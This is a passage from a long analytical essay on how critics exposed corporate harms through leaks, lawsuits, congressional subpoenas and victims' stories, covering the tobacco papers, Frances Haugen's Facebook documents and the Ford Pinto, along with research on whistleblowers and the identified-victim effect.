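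The lawyer had a point. The library had turned stolen copies into a public collection that scholars could cite, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) gave almost all of its 19 July 1995 issue to five articles about them. But more than 30 book publishers turned down the longer version, because their lawyers thought that even a libel suit the company was bound to lose would be expensive to defend.

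Williams was easy to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) reported that the company's court papers included statements from former colleagues who called him devious. Scruggs later bought him a house and a sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year, and a Brown and Williamson lawyer pressed him about the money while he was under oath. None of this did much to discredit the papers. The company had to claim them as its own to demand them back as stolen property, so it could hardly call them forgeries. It could still say that readers had misunderstood them, and it released other studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive. Glantz added what the company released to his collection, which grew to about 10,000 pages.

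### What a scientist could add

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, ran research and development at Brown and Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. One of his first jobs as a critic was for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which paid him to interpret a set of Philip Morris papers about cigarettes less likely to start fires, because its producer could not follow the science. He also privately explained cigarette chemistry to Food and Drug Administration officials.

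Wigand's own evidence was mostly about things with little written record. He said he had asked Sandefur, the chief executive, to remove coumarin, a flavouring that had harmed laboratory animals, from a pipe tobacco. In *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), a magazine profile, Wigand says Sandefur told him this would hurt sales. Wigand then asked the company's toxicologist, Scott Appleton, to write a memo supporting him, and Appleton refused. If Wigand's account is right, there was no memo for Williams to copy or for a court to demand. But nobody else confirmed the conversation, and Appleton declined to comment.

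Wigand could also describe how a record had been edited. Testifying in Mississippi's lawsuit in November 1995, he said that a company lawyer had cut the minutes of a scientific meeting down to a few pages. Someone who found only the short version could not tell what was missing.

Yeaman's memo left open what Sandefur believed in 1994, when he swore that nicotine was not addictive. Wigand mattered most on this question. He had worked with Sandefur until a year earlier, and said Sandefur had often spoken of being in the nicotine delivery business. Jurors might doubt a dismissed employee, but they could compare his account with the memo, which the company's own lawyer had written in 1963.

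The company could therefore call Williams a thief, while it could dispute Wigand's memory and honesty and accuse him of breaking a confidentiality agreement. CBS held back its interview with Wigand for a time because of the threat of a suit over that agreement. Wigand went from a salary of about $300,000 to teaching high school for roughly a tenth of that.

Lawyers can get some of the same help at less risk from an expert who never worked for the company. Minnesota's first witness against the tobacco companies was Richard Hurt, director of the Mayo Clinic's Nicotine Dependence Center, who had studied their internal papers. He told the jury he "had not even dreamed" that the companies had done so much work on nicotine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Papers Surprised Him, Expert Says*. Hurt had signed no confidentiality agreement and had no industry job to lose. He could explain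 the chemistry with authority, but unlike an insider, he had no conversations with Sandefur to report.

### Discovery in Minnesota

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant records and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge rules on refusals. Smokers had this right from their first suits in the 1950s but got very little from it for about forty years. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) blames the cost. Tobacco lawyers contested each request, so a smoker's lawyer needed a hearing to get even routine papers. The tobacco lawyers also won orders that kept those papers confidential, so the next smoker's lawyer had to start again. One lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company won by making the other side spend all its money, not by spending all its own. A law firm that had fought the industry in New Jersey for ten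 years asked to withdraw in 1993.

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued in August 1994, and they could afford to keep going. The companies offered them only what they had already handed over in earlier cases. Many lawyers thought that this, together with Williams's papers, was enough. The eventual totals suggest otherwise:

| Company | Pages produced before the Minnesota case | Pages produced in Minnesota |
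|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| Brown and Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| British American Tobacco group | None | Several million |

Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton represented Minnesota against the tobacco companies and had reason to make the fight sound heroic, but the page counts and court orders do not depend on their account. The companies' lawyers claimed not to know what "addictive" and "smoking and health" meant. Philip Morris withheld documents kept by its foreign affiliates, which the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, called an "egregious attempt to hide information". American Tobacco never fully complied with the court's orders. The judge fined it and its new owner, Brown and Williamson, and told the jurors they could assume that the missing research would have hurt the companies' case.

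Minnesota's most useful early win was getting the companies' indexes of their own papers, which let its lawyers see what existed and ask for it. The fight took sixteen months, eight orders and appeals as far as the US Supreme Court. R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index. The court pointed out that five lawyers, each reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to read nine million pages. At that speed, the 35 million pages that eventually arrived would have taken about 37 years.

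The last dispute was over privilege, the rule that lets a party withhold confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients, and papers that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The companies claimed it for more than 230,000 documents. Minnesota's lawyers had found signs that the companies ran scientific research through their lawyers to keep the results secret. A company could then withhold a study on cancer as if it were legal advice. Minnesota argued that a scientific finding does not become legal advice when a lawyer receives it, and that privilege does not protect communications that help to carry out a crime or a fraud.

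Fitzpatrick ruled on the privilege claims largely by category, and ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of the 230,000 documents they had withheld. The companies objected that neither the trial judge, nor the special master who advised him, nor the appeals court had looked at the documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Orders Release of Industry Documents*. The complaint is serious, but checking all 230,000 at ten minutes each would have taken one person nearly twenty years. Privilege also matters outside tobacco cases. A paper published by The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, cites the US Supreme Court's old warning that lawyers would give worse advice and prepare cases less fairly if opponents could read their notes. Even a Minnesota lawyer who thought the tobacco papers damning called some of them examples of "good lawyering", according to The Christian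 Science Monitor's *Once-Secret Files May Torch Tobacco Defense*.

Minnesota got the 39,000 documents on 7 April 1998, late in the trial, and the companies settled on 8 May, just before the jury would have begun deliberating. The documents may be part of the reason they settled. The companies said they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008) reports, and that may be part of the reason too. Since the jury gave no verdict, nobody knows how the documents would have affected its decision.

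The public would not have seen most of the documents if the case had ended in an ordinary settlement. Minnesota's lawyers used only about 2,000 documents at trial, according to WHO's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002). The settlement required the companies to open the rest, about six million documents in all, to the public in one warehouse in Minneapolis and another in Guildford, England. The 46-state settlement later that year required them to put their documents on websites too. A plaintiff who cared only about money could have given up public disclosure for a larger sum.

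### Demands from Congress

A congressional committee can demand papers without suing anyone, and its members can publish them with little fear of being sued. In May 1994 Brown and Williamson obtained a Kentucky court order to inspect the papers Waxman held. A federal judge soon blocked the company from enforcing its demands against members of Congress, because the Constitution protects their legislative work from such interference. That protection did not cover Williams, who had taken the papers.

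The hard part is finding a committee chair who wants to ask for the documents. Waxman lost his chair when Republicans won the House in 1994. Thomas Bliley of Virginia, one of the tobacco industry's closest allies, chaired the full Commerce Committee from 1995. Yet in December 1997 Bliley subpoenaed 847 documents that the companies said were privileged, and published them on the internet. Gibson and Pope report in *Big Tobacco Companies' Stonewalling Documented* that the industry wanted Congress to approve a $368.5 billion settlement that would shield it from many lawsuits, and that Bliley said Congress needed to see the papers first. The companies could have refused and gone to court, but they would have been fighting the committee whose help they needed.

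Bliley's committee also obtained the 39,000 Minnesota documents and posted them on 22 April 1998, fifteen days after Minnesota's lawyers received them. The committee could move this quickly because years of litigation had already established which papers to ask for. But Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* found the companies' public indexes poor and the search software awkward, and concluded that very few reporters or researchers had studied the collection closely.

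### How Frances Haugen released the Facebook papers

Haugen could collect documents more easily than Williams could. Facebook employees posted research and argued about it on an internal network that most of them could read, and she photographed tens of thousands of pages on her screen with a phone. She had joined in 2019 to work on misinformation and left in May 2021. Much of what she copied came from other teams.

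Before her name became public, she had help from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law group whose founder, John Tye, had been a whistleblower at the State Department. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Securities law prohibits misleading shareholders, not harming teenagers' body image, so the complaints had to compare what Facebook knew with what it had said in public. Filing them also brought her under a law written to protect people who report to the SEC, which Williams and Wigand never had.

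The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories from Frances Haugen's Facebook documents on 13 September 2021 without naming her. She identified herself on *60 Minutes* on 3 October, so readers had been discussing the documents for almost three weeks before Facebook could criticise her by name. Two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee. Her lawyers gave Congress copies of the documents with some names blacked out, and on 25 October a group of other news organisations began publishing stories from those copies.

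Facebook questioned Haugen's knowledge more than her honesty. While she was testifying, a spokesman correctly pointed out that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram. On Instagram, she was more like Williams, who could produce documents, than Wigand, who could describe meetings. Mark Zuckerberg said that critics were trying to "selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture". Facebook had already published two of the research presentations with its own notes, which gave outsiders more material for checking both sides' claims.

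### Comparing the routes

| | Time to publication | What came out | Danger to the insider | The company's likeliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Two years after he lost his job | About 4,000 pages | Lawsuit, gag order, fear of prosecution | A thief took them and wanted money |
| Wigand | Nearly three years after his dismissal | His own account | Lawsuit, attacks on his character | He is lying and broke his contract |
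| Haugen | Four months after she left | Tens of thousands of pages | Facebook did not sue | She chose them selectively |
| Minnesota lawsuit | Almost four years | About 35 million pages | No insider needed | The court overrode our privilege |
| House subpoena, 1998 | About two weeks after the court release | The 39,000 disputed documents | No insider needed | These are privileged |

A leak is usually quicker than a lawsuit and requires no money or legal claim, but critics get only what one person could reach and thought worth copying. Documents obtained through discovery are largely free from the charge that they were stolen. Lawyers still choose what to copy, and Minnesota's copied only 1–2% of the papers in the Minneapolis warehouse, according to *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999). But the companies and everyone else could read the rest and object if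 the sample was unfair, which nobody can do with papers that a leaker left behind.

Even 35 million pages are not a full record. Thomas Osdene, Philip Morris's research director, wrote a note by hand about sending documents to Cologne and destroying others. When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about it, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a history drawn from the archive, says its findings are probably conservative because the companies had destroyed papers. Companies also learn to write less down. In 1984 an R.J. Reynolds newsletter warned staff that marking a memo "destroy after reading" would only show an opposing lawyer that it was the smoking gun. So discovery probably works best on companies that do not yet expect it.

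### What happens to insiders

Whistleblowers often fare as badly as Williams and Wigand did. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the auditors or the SEC did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress, or had seen their duties change significantly. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) found that 69% of the whistleblowers they surveyed had lost their jobs or retired under pressure.

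These figures come from the whistleblowers themselves, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study covers only cases that became public scandals. It therefore leaves out employees who reported a problem to a manager and saw it fixed. Surveys of ordinary workers are not much more reliable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that the share of people reporting misconduct who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 22% in 2013 to 79% in 2020. Changes in how the surveys were done probably explain more of that rise than changes in how managers behaved. The evidence shows that retaliation is common against people who publicly expose serious wrongdoing, but not how common it is against everyone who speaks up.

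Money seems to bring more people forward. American law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of what the government recovers. Many such frauds are in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that where court rulings had made these rewards more generous, insiders filed more suits and the government settled a larger share of them. A reward set by statute is also easier to defend in front of a jury than a gift from a trial lawyer.

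Since 2010 the SEC has run its own programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties in cases worth more than $1 million. A worker who reports a danger that breaks none of the laws these schemes cover gets no award. Legal protection has similar gaps, because the United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees and each statute covers particular subjects. SEC rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting to the agency, but they do not give the same protection to someone who takes documents to a newspaper. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that employees can sue under the 2010 law's ban on retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so an engineer who warns only her manager, as most people would do first, has to look for protection under other laws.

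## Victims the public does not blame

A company can easily put off repairing a defect that has hurt nobody, such as a fuel tank that an engineer has warned her manager about. Once the defect hurts someone, critics can say the company wronged a particular person, and that person can sue. Discovery, the court process that uncovered most of the tobacco papers, is open only to people with a legal claim, and a passenger with burns has a stronger claim than an owner who worries about his tank.

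Victims are also a risk for critics, because people who hear about an injury want to know what the injured person did, and companies can answer with the misuse account. Critics therefore do best with victims who did nothing to cause the harm, or at least nothing most people would blame them for.

### Richard Grimshaw

On 28 May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving Richard Grimshaw, aged 13, from Anaheim to Barstow in a six-month-old Pinto when it stalled in the middle lane of a freeway. A part in the carburettor had soaked up fuel and sunk, which flooded the engine. A Ford Galaxie hit the car from behind, and flames filled the Pinto. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear, and doctors expected to operate on him for another ten years, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

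Grimshaw was not driving and had not chosen the car, which stalled because of a faulty part. Ford could not blame him, so it disputed the speed of the crash. It said the Galaxie had struck at more than 50 miles per hour, and Grimshaw's lawyers accepted that no fuel system would hold at that speed. But they put the speed at 28 to 37 miles per hour. Both sides had plenty of evidence, and the jury found for Grimshaw.

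Because he sued, his lawyers had six months in court to set out what Ford knew. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme, testified that top managers went ahead with the car knowing that the tank could rupture at low speed and that cheap fixes existed. The lawyers also produced an engineers' report that a group vice president and others discussed in April 1971. The report covered how much Ford would save by delaying protective linings that cost $4 to $8 a car.

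This evidence counts against Lee and Ermann's view that nobody at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car. The California Court of Appeal thought the crash results had reached the executives who approved the Pinto, including Iacocca. But an appeals court reviewing a verdict has to read the evidence in the winner's favour, so its opinion is not a neutral history. The April 1971 meeting also took place eight months after production began, so it can only be evidence of a decision not to change the fuel tank.

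The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after deductions for money he had already received, and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The *Washington Post* headlined a story about the jurors "We Wanted Ford to Take Notice". The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million by telling Grimshaw to accept that sum or face a new trial, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award.

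Gray's family received $559,680 but no punitive damages, because California did not let heirs claim them in a wrongful death suit. Her estate could have claimed them because she lived for three days, but its administrator had not sued. If she had died at once, nobody could have claimed them, a distinction the court itself found hard to justify. Ford therefore faced a much larger penalty for her passenger's burns than for her death.

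People remember the $125 million figure, but Ford never paid that amount. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) pointed out on its blog that a *Los Angeles Times* story had wrongly said an appeals court ordered Ford to pay it.

### Two years of Pinto coverage

In *Corporate Homicide*, Swigert and Farrell tested their theory of how such victims affect a company's reputation on the *Washington Post*'s coverage of the Pinto. They searched the paper's index from January 1970 to September 1978. The first story on the fuel tank was a column by Jack Anderson and Les Whitten on 30 December 1976. They counted the lines the paper gave to the subject from then until the day after the Indiana indictment in September 1978, and divided that time into three periods.

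They separated lines that described deaths and injuries from lines that described the design flaw. They also counted accusing references, meaning mentions of danger, of Ford's knowledge and unwillingness to act, and of civil or criminal liability. They noted whether the paper showed Ford as repentant.

| | Dec 1976 – Jul 1977 | Jul 1977 – Feb 1978 | Feb – Sep 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines on the fuel tank | 68 | 338 | 708 |
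| Lines on personal harm | 6 | 45 | 50 |
| Lines on the mechanical defect | 8 | 39 | 31 |
| Personal harm as a share of those two | 43% | 54% | 62% |
| Accusing references per 100 lines | 13.2 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| References showing Ford as unrepentant | Almost no coverage of Ford's response | 16 of 16 | 16 of 23 |

In the last two periods combined, 82% of references to Ford's response showed the company as unrepentant, and three-quarters of those came from its own spokespeople. Ford called the Grimshaw award "unreasonable and unwarranted". When the Indiana grand jury asked to hear from Henry Ford II and Iacocca, the company offered other employees instead.

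The writing also changed. Anderson and Whitten had written about people dying in fires in one sentence and the position of the tank in another. By August 1978 a reporter was writing that a boy's "father was trapped inside as the fuel tank ruptured and burst into flames", a sentence in which the reader cannot separate the death from the defect.

Swigert and Farrell concluded that this attention to injured people helped turn a consumer problem into a crime. The figures support that conclusion less firmly than Swigert and Farrell suggest. They read one newspaper closely, though they compared it with three others and saw no apparent differences. The counts are also small. In the first period, one more line about a victim would have moved the share of personal harm by several points, and the rise from 54% to 62% compares two periods with about 80 lines each. The share rose mostly because lines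 about the defect fell from 39 to 31, while lines about victims increased only from 45 to 50. They report the increase in lines about victims as 111%, but their table shows 11%.

The number of accusing references rose from 9 to 43 to 103, but their share of the coverage hardly changed, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. The *Post* wrote about Ford roughly ten times as much in 1978 as in early 1977, but not in harsher terms. Readers who see an accusation ten times may well be angrier than readers who see it once, but the study did not measure readers' reactions.

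Lawsuits were an obvious cause of the increase, because they produce dated events that reporters can cover. In August 1978 the *Post* reported that Ford would pay $600,000 to a seven-year-old who had been badly burned in a Pinto crash that killed both his parents. That month Ralph Nader told the paper that the controversy centred on the Pinto rather than the Chevrolet Vega because Ford fought crash victims in court while General Motors settled with them. If he was right, a victim's story spreads partly because the company fights the case.

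### Why juries blamed smokers

Tobacco is the hard case, because the typical victim had bought the product and used it as intended, often for decades and against advice. In 1962 a Pittsburgh jury found that smoking had helped cause the lung cancer of Otto Pritchard, a carpenter, but still sided with the cigarette maker, Liggett & Myers, because Pritchard had accepted the risk. By the 1990s people had brought more than 800 suits against tobacco companies, and the companies had paid no damages.

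Rose Cipollone's lawyers had obtained internal industry papers and had a sympathetic family, but these usual resources helped little. She began smoking at 16, in 1942, and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a federal jury in Newark found her 80% responsible for her illness and Liggett 20%. Under New Jersey law a person more than half to blame could recover nothing. The jury's only award was $400,000 to her husband, because it found that Liggett's early advertising had amounted to a promise of safety. An appeals court overturned the award in 1990, and the family later dropped the case.

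Better documents did persuade some juries. In 1996 a jury in Jacksonville, Florida, saw Brown and Williamson papers of the kind Merrell Williams copied and awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a smoker with lung cancer. The company eventually paid. But a lawyer who had to win 800 cases one smoker at a time would have to answer the argument about willpower in each case.

### Plaintiffs who had not smoked

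Critics made more progress once they found plaintiffs who had never chosen to smoke. In May 1994 Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. He summarized the claim as "you caused the health crisis; you pay for it". The companies could not ask a state why it had not quit, as they could ask a smoker.

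Moore's lawyers also chose a court in which a judge would decide the case without a jury. Florida's legislature went further in 1994, when it barred the companies from using a patient's own choices as a defence in suits by the state and allowed the state to prove causation with statistics. The state no longer had to show which company's cigarettes had made which patient ill, the difficulty Gifford describes in suits over cigarettes and asbestos.

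The companies had a serious economic reply. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that smokers already paid their way through cigarette taxes, and that by dying early they saved governments money on pensions and nursing homes. Hardly any company wants to say this in public. Philip Morris apologised in 2001 after newspapers reported a study it had commissioned, which showed that the Czech government gained from smoking, partly through early deaths.

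Campaigners also drew attention to children. According to a 1994 Surgeon General's report, nearly nine in ten adults who had smoked daily had tried their first cigarette by the age of 18. If that is right, the choice to smoke, which the companies described as an adult's, was usually made by a teenager who then became addicted. David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration, called smoking a "pediatric disease". Researchers reported in 1991 that 91% of the six-year-olds they tested could match Joe Camel, R.J. Reynolds's advertising cartoon, with a picture of a cigarette. Recognising the camel did not mean that a child smoked, but parents could be angry about the advertising anyway.

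Flight attendants were the clearest victims. Norma Broin, who had never smoked, learned at 32 that she had lung cancer after working for years in smoky aircraft cabins. In 1991 she and other attendants sued the tobacco companies in Miami on behalf of about 60,000 non-smoking colleagues. The companies settled during the trial in October 1997 for $300 million, which went to a medical research foundation rather than to the attendants.

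Each attendant could still sue for her own illness, and in those suits the companies had the burden of proof on whether second-hand smoke causes certain diseases. Most attendants whose cases came to trial in the following years lost. Lynn French won $5.5 million in 2002, and the judge cut the award to $500,000. The jurors had no reason to blame these women, but each woman still had to persuade them that smoke in the cabin had caused her own sinusitis or cancer.

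### The 1998 settlement

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately in 1997 and 1998, for about $40 billion between them. On 23 November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown and Williamson and Lorillard, reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. Its main terms were these:

- The companies would pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, with payments continuing after that and rising or falling with cigarette sales.
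- They would stop using cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on public transport and branded clothing, and would not target people under 18.
- They would close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, the bodies through which they had lobbied and disputed the science.
- They would pay for a foundation to discourage smoking among the young, which later ran the "truth" campaign, and put their documents online.
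- The states would drop their claims for past and future health costs. Individual smokers kept the right to sue.

Critics won substantial changes in company conduct but no equally clear victory on public blame, since the companies admitted no wrongdoing. Smokers paid most of the bill through higher prices. The leading companies raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack on the day of the agreement, which probably did more to reduce smoking than the advertising rules. The states could spend the money as they liked, and most spent little of it on preventing smoking. Because the payments follow sales, states also receive more money when people keep smoking. By making the state the victim, the lawyers avoided the argument about smokers' willpower, but the money went to the state instead of the people who were ill.

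### Teenage girls and bereaved parents

Critics had accused Facebook of harming its users for years before Haugen's leak. In 2018 the company admitted that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, might have improperly obtained data on up to 87 million people. Many people blamed Facebook for spreading false news. In both cases the victims were millions of adults who had signed up freely, and most could not name an injury. Americans also disagreed along party lines about which posts were false and whether Facebook removed too many or too few.

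The *Wall Street Journal* series covered many subjects, including vaccines, human trafficking and special treatment for celebrities, but senators concentrated on teenage girls. It is hard to argue that a 14-year-old accepted the risk, and neither Democrats nor Republicans wanted to defend the company against girls that young. The slides on body image also gave reporters a statistic about the harm. At a hearing on 30 September 2021, Senator Edward Markey called Instagram "that first childhood cigarette", borrowing the strongest argument of the tobacco campaign. Three days earlier, Facebook had paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram.

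The public knew the girls in the survey only as statistics, but parents who had lost children spoke about them by name. Molly Russell, from London, died in 2017 at the age of 14. Her father, Ian Russell, spoke publicly in January 2019 about the self-harm material she had seen on Instagram, and the next month Instagram said it would ban graphic images of self-harm. The announcement came more than two years before the leak, so a named victim and press coverage were enough to change that policy without internal documents.

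At the 2022 inquest, the court heard that about 2,100 of the 16,300 posts Molly saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. Coroners in England cannot rule on legal liability, but this conclusion made the effects of online content part of the official account of her death.

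In the United States, Matthew Bergman, who had spent his career representing people with asbestos disease, set up a law firm for families after Haugen testified. In January 2022 he sued Meta and Snap for Tammy Rodriguez, whose 11-year-old daughter had died the year before. In such a case, the company would naturally blame the parent, so her lawyers said in the complaint that Rodriguez had taken away her daughter's devices and that the girl ran away to get back online.

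In January 2024 parents held up photographs of their children at a Senate hearing, and Zuckerberg, under pressure from a senator, turned round and told them he was sorry for what they had been through. He expressed sympathy without accepting that Meta had caused the deaths. *Corporate Homicide* cites patients in Japanese pollution lawsuits who wanted company presidents to say "I'm sorry", and Zuckerberg's words would probably not have satisfied them. The parents got the attention of nearly every senator, and that July the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3. The bill did not become law because the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

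### Experiments on identified victims

Campaigners often say that people respond to one named person and ignore large numbers. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiment behind that belief. The researchers paid 121 people at an American university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, and others had a picture and short description of one little girl. People who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about the girl gave $2.83.

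Half the participants had first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson reduced gifts to the girl to $1.36, while gifts after the statistics stayed about the same, at $1.26. In another experiment, donors gave much less when the letter included both the girl and the statistics than when it included the girl alone.

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that people gave more to build a house for a family that a charity had already chosen than for one it had yet to choose, though they learned nothing about either family. They also noted that people usually judge an identified victim after the harm is done, which makes blame and responsibility more salient. In later work, they found that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones and punished them more. That finding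 may help critics more than the one about donations, because a famous company is easy to identify.

The donation finding has not held up well. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them, which accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in giving. The effect was about twice as large for a single victim. It was reliable mainly when the victim was a poor child, shown in a photograph, who was not responsible for the trouble. Identifying a group did not increase giving and may have slightly reduced it.

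Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and put the correlation at 0.002. They also ran their own version of the Small, Loewenstein and Slovic experiment, which had attributed about 6% of the variation in giving to identification (a partial eta squared of 0.06). FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the new result as 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.003, and records the replication as failed. Another team repeated a similar experiment, asking 1,835 Americans how much of an imagined $5 they would give to sick children, and also found no effect.

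So a name and a photograph alone will probably not help a critic much. These experiments are only indirect evidence about Ford or Meta, though. Participants read one short text and decided whether to give a few dollars to a stranger, and none had to decide whether a company was to blame. Newspaper readers, by contrast, saw stories about burned children for two years. In studies of support for policies instead of donations, describing a single victim has generally been less persuasive than giving statistics.

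In her 2011 paper "Someone to blame", the psychologist Tehila Kogut reported that identifying a victim can make people help less when they think he is responsible for his own trouble. Drawing attention to individual smokers may therefore have helped the tobacco companies.

### When a victim's story points to the company

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar described a more general danger of reporting individual cases in his book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He distinguished episodic news, which reports a particular case, from thematic news, which reports a trend or its background. In his experiments, people watched television news containing one kind of report or the other, then said who was responsible for the problem. People who watched a report about one poor person were more likely to blame poor people for poverty, while those who watched a report on poverty in general were more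 likely to blame society or the government. Television news on most of the issues he studied was mainly episodic, so he thought it protected politicians from blame.

Iyengar's findings are less discouraging for anyone who leads with a victim than they look, because his reports on poverty showed no wrongdoer and the Pinto stories did. A film about an unemployed mother shows only her, so viewers who want somebody to blame can only blame her. A story about Grimshaw includes Ford, the tank and Ford's decision not to protect it. Iyengar's findings apply better to a story about a smoker dying at home, or a troubled teenager alone with a phone, where the company never appears and the viewer sees only the person's habits.

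Newspapers may not treat deaths as a company's crime even when the victims are blameless and the responsible employer is easy to identify. In September 1991, 25 workers died in a fire at the Imperial Food Products chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, where the owner had kept exits locked. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter. Wright, Cullen and Blankenship (1995), in *The Social Construction of Corporate Violence*, analysed the newspaper coverage and found that reporters mostly attributed the deaths to the state's weak enforcement of safety rules. Reporters did not at first present the deaths as a crime, and later gave the convictions little publicity.

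A victim's story therefore leads people to blame the company when it includes something the company did and no other culprit is easier to blame. In Hamlet, the state was an easy culprit because its inspectors had never visited the plant. In the Pinto case, reporters could have made much more of NHTSA's 1974 rejection of a recall petition, but they had Ford's crash tests, a well-known consumer advocate who kept naming the company, and a defendant that fought in public.

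Reporters can also connect one case to others like it. After describing the seven-year-old's toes and skin grafts, the *Post*'s August 1978 story continued, "The case is one in a nationwide series involving Pinto models". Iyengar's episodic reports lacked this context, which gives readers less reason to ask what this family did wrong. But the story also resembles the letter that combined the little girl with the statistics and raised less money. Nobody seems to have tested whether that combination also leads people to blame a company more, which matters more to critics than its effect on donations.

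## How investigative reporting reaches officials

Unlike newspaper readers, NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, could make a company recall a car. It had the critics' complaint about the Pinto from April 1974 but took no action for more than three years, then opened an inquiry within days of a magazine article about the car.

Reporters had changed the complaint in the meantime. A reporter with a lot of evidence picks out a few facts, drops most of the qualifications and names someone responsible. If he also criticises the officials who failed to act, their inaction becomes a decision they may have to defend to Congress or the press.

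### The petition and the column

The Center for Auto Safety based its 1974 petition on lawyers' reports of three deaths and four serious injuries in Pinto fires. NHTSA decided that this was too little evidence to justify a defect investigation. In *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, the Center says instead that the petition "languished" at the agency until 1977, but in both accounts no investigation followed.

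NHTSA had some reason to refuse. Seven casualties was a small number for a model that had already sold more than a million cars, and the reports came from lawyers representing clients. NHTSA also had no good way to check them, because its national database of fatal accidents began only in 1975. Even then, the database recorded whether a car had burned after a rear-end crash but not whether the fire or the impact had killed the people inside.

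The well-known columnists Jack Anderson and Les Whitten put the fuel tank problem before official Washington in their *Washington Post* column of 30 December 1976. The headline, "Auto Maker Shuns Safer Gas Tank", summed up the critics' case. But the column ran on page 7 of the second section, the *Post* printed little more on the subject over the next seven months, and NHTSA did not open an investigation.

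### What Dowie did with the evidence

Mother Jones, then a small left-wing magazine about a year old, published Mark Dowie's article on the Ford Pinto in August 1977, after six months of work. Much of his material reached him indirectly. Accident investigators working for police and insurers had noticed the Pinto's weakness and encouraged lawyers to look at Ford. Lawyers preparing cases against the company gave documents to the Center for Auto Safety, which opened its files to Dowie. Harley Copp, the former head of Ford's crash-testing programme, later said that he had also been a major source, according to a note in *Polishing up the Pinto*.

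Dowie had hundreds of documents, but he opened with two car fires. In the first, Arjay Miller, then Ford's president, escaped from his burning Lincoln in the mid-1960s and later told senators about a safer fabric tank that Ford was testing. In the second, a woman's Pinto stalled, another car hit it at 28 miles per hour, and her 13-year-old passenger survived with severe burns. Dowie changed the names and set the crash in Minneapolis, but the details match Richard Grimshaw's crash so closely that it was probably the same one. Within two paragraphs, readers learned that someone at the top of Ford had understood the danger years before a child was severely burned.

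The article's main subject was Ford's eight-year fight, mostly through technical filings, against Standard 301, the federal rule on fuel leaks in crashes. Dowie turned the filings into a story about a tactic. He wrote that Ford raised one objection at a time so that the agency had to study each before hearing the next. First the company argued that car fires were rare, then that rear-end collisions were rare, and finally that the impact killed people before the fire did. He reduced the economics to one question, how much the reader's own life was worth, and gave Ford's figure of $200,000. In simplifying, he made errors about the memo that the trade publication WardsAuto was still pointing out decades later.

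Dowie also gave the story a villain, Lee Iacocca. An unnamed engineer described him chewing his cigar, looking out of the window and telling staff to get back to work whenever a safety problem threatened the schedule. Dowie said that Iacocca was not solely to blame, but gave readers a much clearer picture of him than of anyone else.

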